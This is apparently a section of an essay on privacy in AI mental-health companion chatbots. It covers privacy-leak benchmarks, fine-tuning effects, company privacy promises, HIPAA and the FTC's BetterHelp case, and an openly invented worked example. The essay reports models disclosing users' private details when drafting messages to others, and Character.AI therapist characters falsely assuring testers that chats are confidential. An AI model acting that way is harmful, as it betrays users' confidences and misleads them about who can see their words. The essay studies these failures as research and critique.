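Debates about companion systems often merge three largely independent questions: whether the company obtained its training data fairly, whether the model leaks that data, and whether the system handles its own users' disclosures properly.

A company could train on therapy sessions without asking anyone, using differential privacy strong enough that no patient's words can be extracted, but it would still have taken the sessions unfairly. Another company could write all its training dialogues from scratch, as the Therabot team did, and have no patients' secrets to leak. Its chatbot might still mention a user's drinking when asked to draft a message to the user's sister about a family dinner.

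Tests of memorization cannot detect that last failure, because the system learned about the drinking from the user herself and kept it in its memory of past conversations. Researchers test for this failure by giving a model private information and a task that involves someone else.

### How well models keep confidences

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConfAIde, the first widely used test of this kind, which is based on contextual integrity. The test has four levels of increasing difficulty. At the first, a model rates how sensitive a type of information is. At the second, it judges whether people would accept that information going to a certain recipient for a certain use. At the third, one person confides in another, who later has a good reason to tell someone else. For example, Emma knows that Oliver once had a rare blood disease, and their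 frightened friend Jack has just learned that he has it too. The model has to write what Emma should say.

At the hardest level, the model reads a transcript of a meeting in which colleagues discuss a secret about someone who joins later, then writes a summary for everyone that must include the public business and omit the secret. Despite instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 revealed secrets in 22% of the third-level stories and 39% of the meeting tasks, and ChatGPT did so in 93% and 57%. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's was 0.8 at the easiest level but only 0.1 at the third. GPT-4 could recognize that health information was sensitive and still fail to keep it from the wrong person.

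Those models are long out of date, and newer work looks more at memory. *HEAMS* (2026) tested several memory systems on 729 tasks in which an assistant could share some facts about a user but had to withhold others.

| What the assistant could draw on | Tasks with a leak | Tasks where it was helpful | Helpful without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Stored information placed in the prompt | 69.0% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
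| A memory system, MilaMem | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem, recalling only what the task needs | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

Memory made the assistant much more helpful, but it leaked information so often that it completed slightly fewer tasks both helpfully and discreetly than it did without memory. Limiting recall to what the task required gave the best balance, but the assistant still leaked information in nearly a third of the tasks. Both Tee and Ash remember past conversations, which several of their users praise. The test probably overstates the risk for a companion system that talks only to its user, and is a better guide to the risk for one that also writes messages, alerts clinicians or contacts relatives.

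Some tests miss leaks between conversations. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that many benchmarks clear an agent's memory after each task, so they can't detect information the agent carries from one task to another.

#### Training on emotional conversations

The content of therapy sessions might affect how a model trained on them handles private information, whether or not the patients consented. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, fine-tuned two small OpenAI models on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations that crowd workers wrote about emotional situations. They then tested the models on 493 scenarios that required a choice about sharing private information. Accuracy fell by 24% in one model and 20% in the other, relative to the original models. Fine-tuning on school mathematics lowered accuracy by less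 than 2%.

The damage would have been easy to miss because scores on a general safety test changed by at most 2%, and common-sense reasoning stayed the same or improved. The most harmful training examples were conversations in which someone described feelings or experiences at length and the assistant responded with empathy, as happens in much therapy. Adding facts such as a user's age or income to the training data made the damage worse, even though the assistant never misused them.

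Nobody has run this experiment on therapy transcripts, and larger models may be more robust. If the effect carries over, patients' consent would not prevent it, and neither would replacing real sessions with scripts, since EmpatheticDialogues was itself written for research. Removing the most damaging tenth of the training examples did help, reducing the losses to 15% and 11%. Putting up to 256 examples of overly forthcoming help in the prompt, without training, had no measurable effect, so a company that builds a companion system by prompting an existing model may avoid the problem.

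#### Rules outside the model

In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) argue that a model shouldn't decide who sees a clinical record. They asked several models to judge 214 disclosures from court cases about HIPAA. The most accurate setup judged 87.8% correctly but allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. Its overall score was high mainly because most of the disclosures were lawful. The models also gave different answers when asked to label the same documents again.

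Thornton and colleagues want accountable people to write the rules and ordinary software to enforce them, so that the model never receives a record it must withhold. A companion system could handle its most serious disclosures the same way. For instance, software could let an emergency contact receive a safety alert but never the conversation that led to it.

This works less well for everyday memory, because no one can write a rule for every subject in advance. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that ChatGPT's memory recorded passing remarks about health as lasting traits in a user's profile, and was especially likely to keep diagnoses. A user may have meant such a remark only for one conversation. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues that opting in to memory doesn't solve this, because the harm comes later, when the system uses information from one setting in another, such as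 an email to a colleague.

Participants in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) accepted a reminder of something they had disclosed if it was relevant to the task, and more readily if the assistant said where the information came from. Both are sensible tests for a companion system. It could mention a user's drinking when she asks about poor sleep, and add that she brought it up last month, but it should leave the drinking out when she wants help with a birthday card.

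### What Tee and Ash promise

Talkspace calls Tee private and confidential. In the App Store, Slingshot tells users that their chats with Ash are "secure and anonymous". The table compares these promises with what the companies have said elsewhere. The entries on Ash's data retention and policy changes come from the privacy policy that Slingshot AI (2024) published 18 months before Ash's launch, and the company may have changed those terms since.

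| | Tee | Ash |
|---|---|---|
| How long the company keeps conversations | As long as it needs them for its stated purposes; users can ask for deletion | Until its purposes are fulfilled (2024); users can press a "delete my data" button |
| What it uses them for | Improving the service and de-identified research; also new products, under the May 2026 policy | Improving the model; research, if the user opts in |
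| Who may read them | Software monitors them and alerts a clinician to signs of risk | Clinicians read some de-identified conversations from users who opted in |
| Changes to the policy | Notice before any material change | No prior notice (2024) |

"Anonymous" is too strong a word for Ash's chats. Under the 2024 policy, Slingshot replaced users' names with codes and kept a key that linked each code to a person. Ash also remembers what users tell it, which requires some way of recognizing them. Users may be anonymous to a researcher who reads their chats, but the company had the means to identify them. Ash's App Store privacy label, which Slingshot supplies, lists identifiers, usage data and diagnostics as data the company may collect, but not conversations.

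Talkspace's statements about human review are hard to reconcile. Its launch release for Tee promised "real-time oversight by licensed clinicians", while its product page says there is "no real-time human monitoring". Both could be loosely true if software watches every conversation and clinicians see only those it flags. But the difference affects users' safety as well as their privacy. The release may put off someone who wants nobody to read her words, and it may lead someone in danger to believe wrongly that a clinician is watching.

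Talkspace is clearer about some limits. It promises not to pass conversations to a user's Talkspace therapist, and to give employers who pay for Tee only anonymous totals. These promises specify who receives what, so a user can understand them and a regulator can check them.

A chatbot can also make promises that its maker never approved. Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026) reports that testers asked five therapist characters on the role-play platform Character.AI about privacy. All five replied that the conversation was confidential, although the company's policies allow it to collect chats and share data with third parties. Testers of companion systems should therefore ask about confidentiality and compare the answer with the privacy policy.

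### What the law protects

Talkspace says on one help page that HIPAA protects conversations with Tee, but on the product page it says that it designed Tee to comply with HIPAA's rules. A company can follow HIPAA's standards without being bound by the law. Frederic Reamer, the social work professor, told ClearHealthCosts that HIPAA probably doesn't cover many AI platforms, though he added that he is not a lawyer. Talkspace has a better case than most that HIPAA covers it, because it bills insurers for therapy. It is less clear whether HIPAA also covers Tee when users pay for it themselves, because Talkspace says that Tee provides no diagnosis or treatment.

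Even if HIPAA applies, it allows disclosure under a court order. The privilege from *Jaffee v. Redmond* is stronger, but it protects patients of licensed therapists, and Talkspace says Tee is not licensed and treats nobody. A lawyer might argue that the privilege applies because clinicians supervise the service, but Talkspace's disclaimer would count against that argument.

Companies have good reason to use such disclaimers. Illinois and Nevada prohibit AI from providing therapy, and Reamer suspects lawyers help companies choose words like "support" to stay within the rules. He doubts regulators will accept such wording if a product does what therapists do. The wording also makes it harder for users to claim the protection that therapy patients have.

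Under Tee's current policy, Talkspace may respond to subpoenas and court orders. Deleting records doesn't fully protect users either, because a court can order a company to preserve them. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep even ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing it over copyright wanted them as possible evidence. That obligation ended in September 2025.

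Companies should therefore avoid absolute promises. Talkspace says in its *Retention Policy*, which covers therapy with humans, that it keeps transcripts for ten years and that a transcript "will not be shared with any third party". But Jennifer Kamrass's former employer obtained her transcript through a court order.

Alongside, a school-based chatbot, shows how a company can be more exact about who will see what a user shares. When a student's conversation suggests a crisis, the chatbot tells the student that a counselor will see the answers to certain questions but not the earlier chat, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*.

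### BetterHelp's broken promise

The main US precedent for a broken promise of this kind involves BetterHelp, an online service that connects people with human therapists. In March 2023, the Federal Trade Commission accused it of sharing customers' email addresses, IP addresses and health questionnaire answers with Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising, after repeatedly promising to keep such information private. For example, BetterHelp had told Facebook which customers had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could show BetterHelp's ads to similar people.

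The FTC accused BetterHelp of revealing that people had looked for a therapist. That information was sensitive enough for the FTC to act, even though it did not accuse the company of sharing what people said in therapy. Without admitting wrongdoing, BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, mostly for refunds, and to stop sharing health data for advertising. The FTC made the order final that July.

The case is useful to people who confide in companion systems because the FTC could act without showing that HIPAA applied. The FTC compared the company's promises with its actions. If a company promised never to train on users' chats and then trained on them, the FTC could bring a similar complaint. Its orders against Everalbum and others suggest that it might also require the company to delete any model trained on those chats.

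But BetterHelp settled, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning. The case also offers little protection to users of a company that promises less privacy, because a policy that openly allows training on chats is hard to call deceptive unless the advertising gives a very different impression. Users may also find it hard to sue. In January 2024, Slingshot AI's terms for Ash required users to arbitrate disputes and give up class actions.

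Tee's November 2026 policy lets Talkspace share identifiers from cookies and similar tools with advertising networks and social media companies for personalized advertising. Talkspace discloses this sharing, whereas BetterHelp, according to the FTC, did not disclose its own. The policy does not extend this sharing to what users tell Tee, but even a visit to a page about mental health support reveals something about the visitor to an advertiser. A user who reads only that Tee is "private and secure" would not expect this sharing.

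### A worked assessment

Consider an invented companion system called Fern, which costs $20 a month. Its maker also sells a documentation tool.

| What an assessor checks | What she finds |
|---|---|
| Training data | 30,000 de-identified transcripts from the documentation tool, and 5,000 dialogues written by clinicians |
| Permission | Therapists accepted the company's terms. Patients signed a form that lets it keep de-identified transcripts for a year "to improve its services". |
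| Risk of identification | An outside team used AI search agents on 500 transcripts and identified nobody |
| Leaks of training data | The model reproduced none of 300 sentences planted in the data, some of them repeated ten times |
| Handling of users' disclosures | Fern revealed something private in 60 of 200 messages it drafted to other people |
| Reuse of users' chats | The company trains on them unless the user opts out |
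| Public claims | "Completely confidential" and "built by clinicians" |

The identification test is reassuring but does not rule out all risk. When an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 500 transcripts that is 0.6%, so an attacker might be able to identify the patients in as many as 180 of the 30,000 transcripts. Better search agents could raise that number later.

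The five views would judge the training data differently.

| View | Verdict | One change that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| De-identification is enough | Acceptable | The outside team correctly identifies several patients |
| The patient must agree | Unacceptable | The company asks each patient about Fern and uses only the sessions of those who agree |
| The use must fit the norms of therapy | Unacceptable | The company offers Fern only to the participating therapists' patients, as part of their care |
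| Sessions should serve other patients | Unacceptable as a paid product | The company gives Fern to public clinics free of charge |
| Private sessions should be left out | Unacceptable | The company trains Fern only on the clinicians' dialogues |

Two of these verdicts could be closer than the table suggests. People who judge Fern by the norms of therapy might accept a public product if the company had strong enough evidence to overcome the presumption against it. Among supporters of sharing, Ballantyne and Schaefer would reject even a free Fern because the transcripts did not come from a public health system, while Porsdam Mann and colleagues might accept the paid version.

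Training Fern only on the clinicians' dialogues would satisfy all five views about the sessions. It might make Fern somewhat worse, and nobody knows by how much. It would not stop Fern from mentioning a user's drinking in a message to her sister. To prevent that, the company would have to limit what Fern recalls when it writes to other people, and then repeat the test.

The company would also have to change its public claims or its practices. "Built by clinicians" leaves out the patients, whose transcripts make up most of the training data. "Completely confidential" is false while the company trains on chats by default, and any company that promises confidentiality should also say that courts can order it to hand over chats.

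Each of the five views can then be applied to Fern's users instead of the patients. A strict supporter of consent would want users to opt in, while someone who thinks de-identification is enough would first want the identification test repeated on users' chats. The defense that Fern is only a consumer product would be weak, because the company told its users that their conversations were completely confidential.
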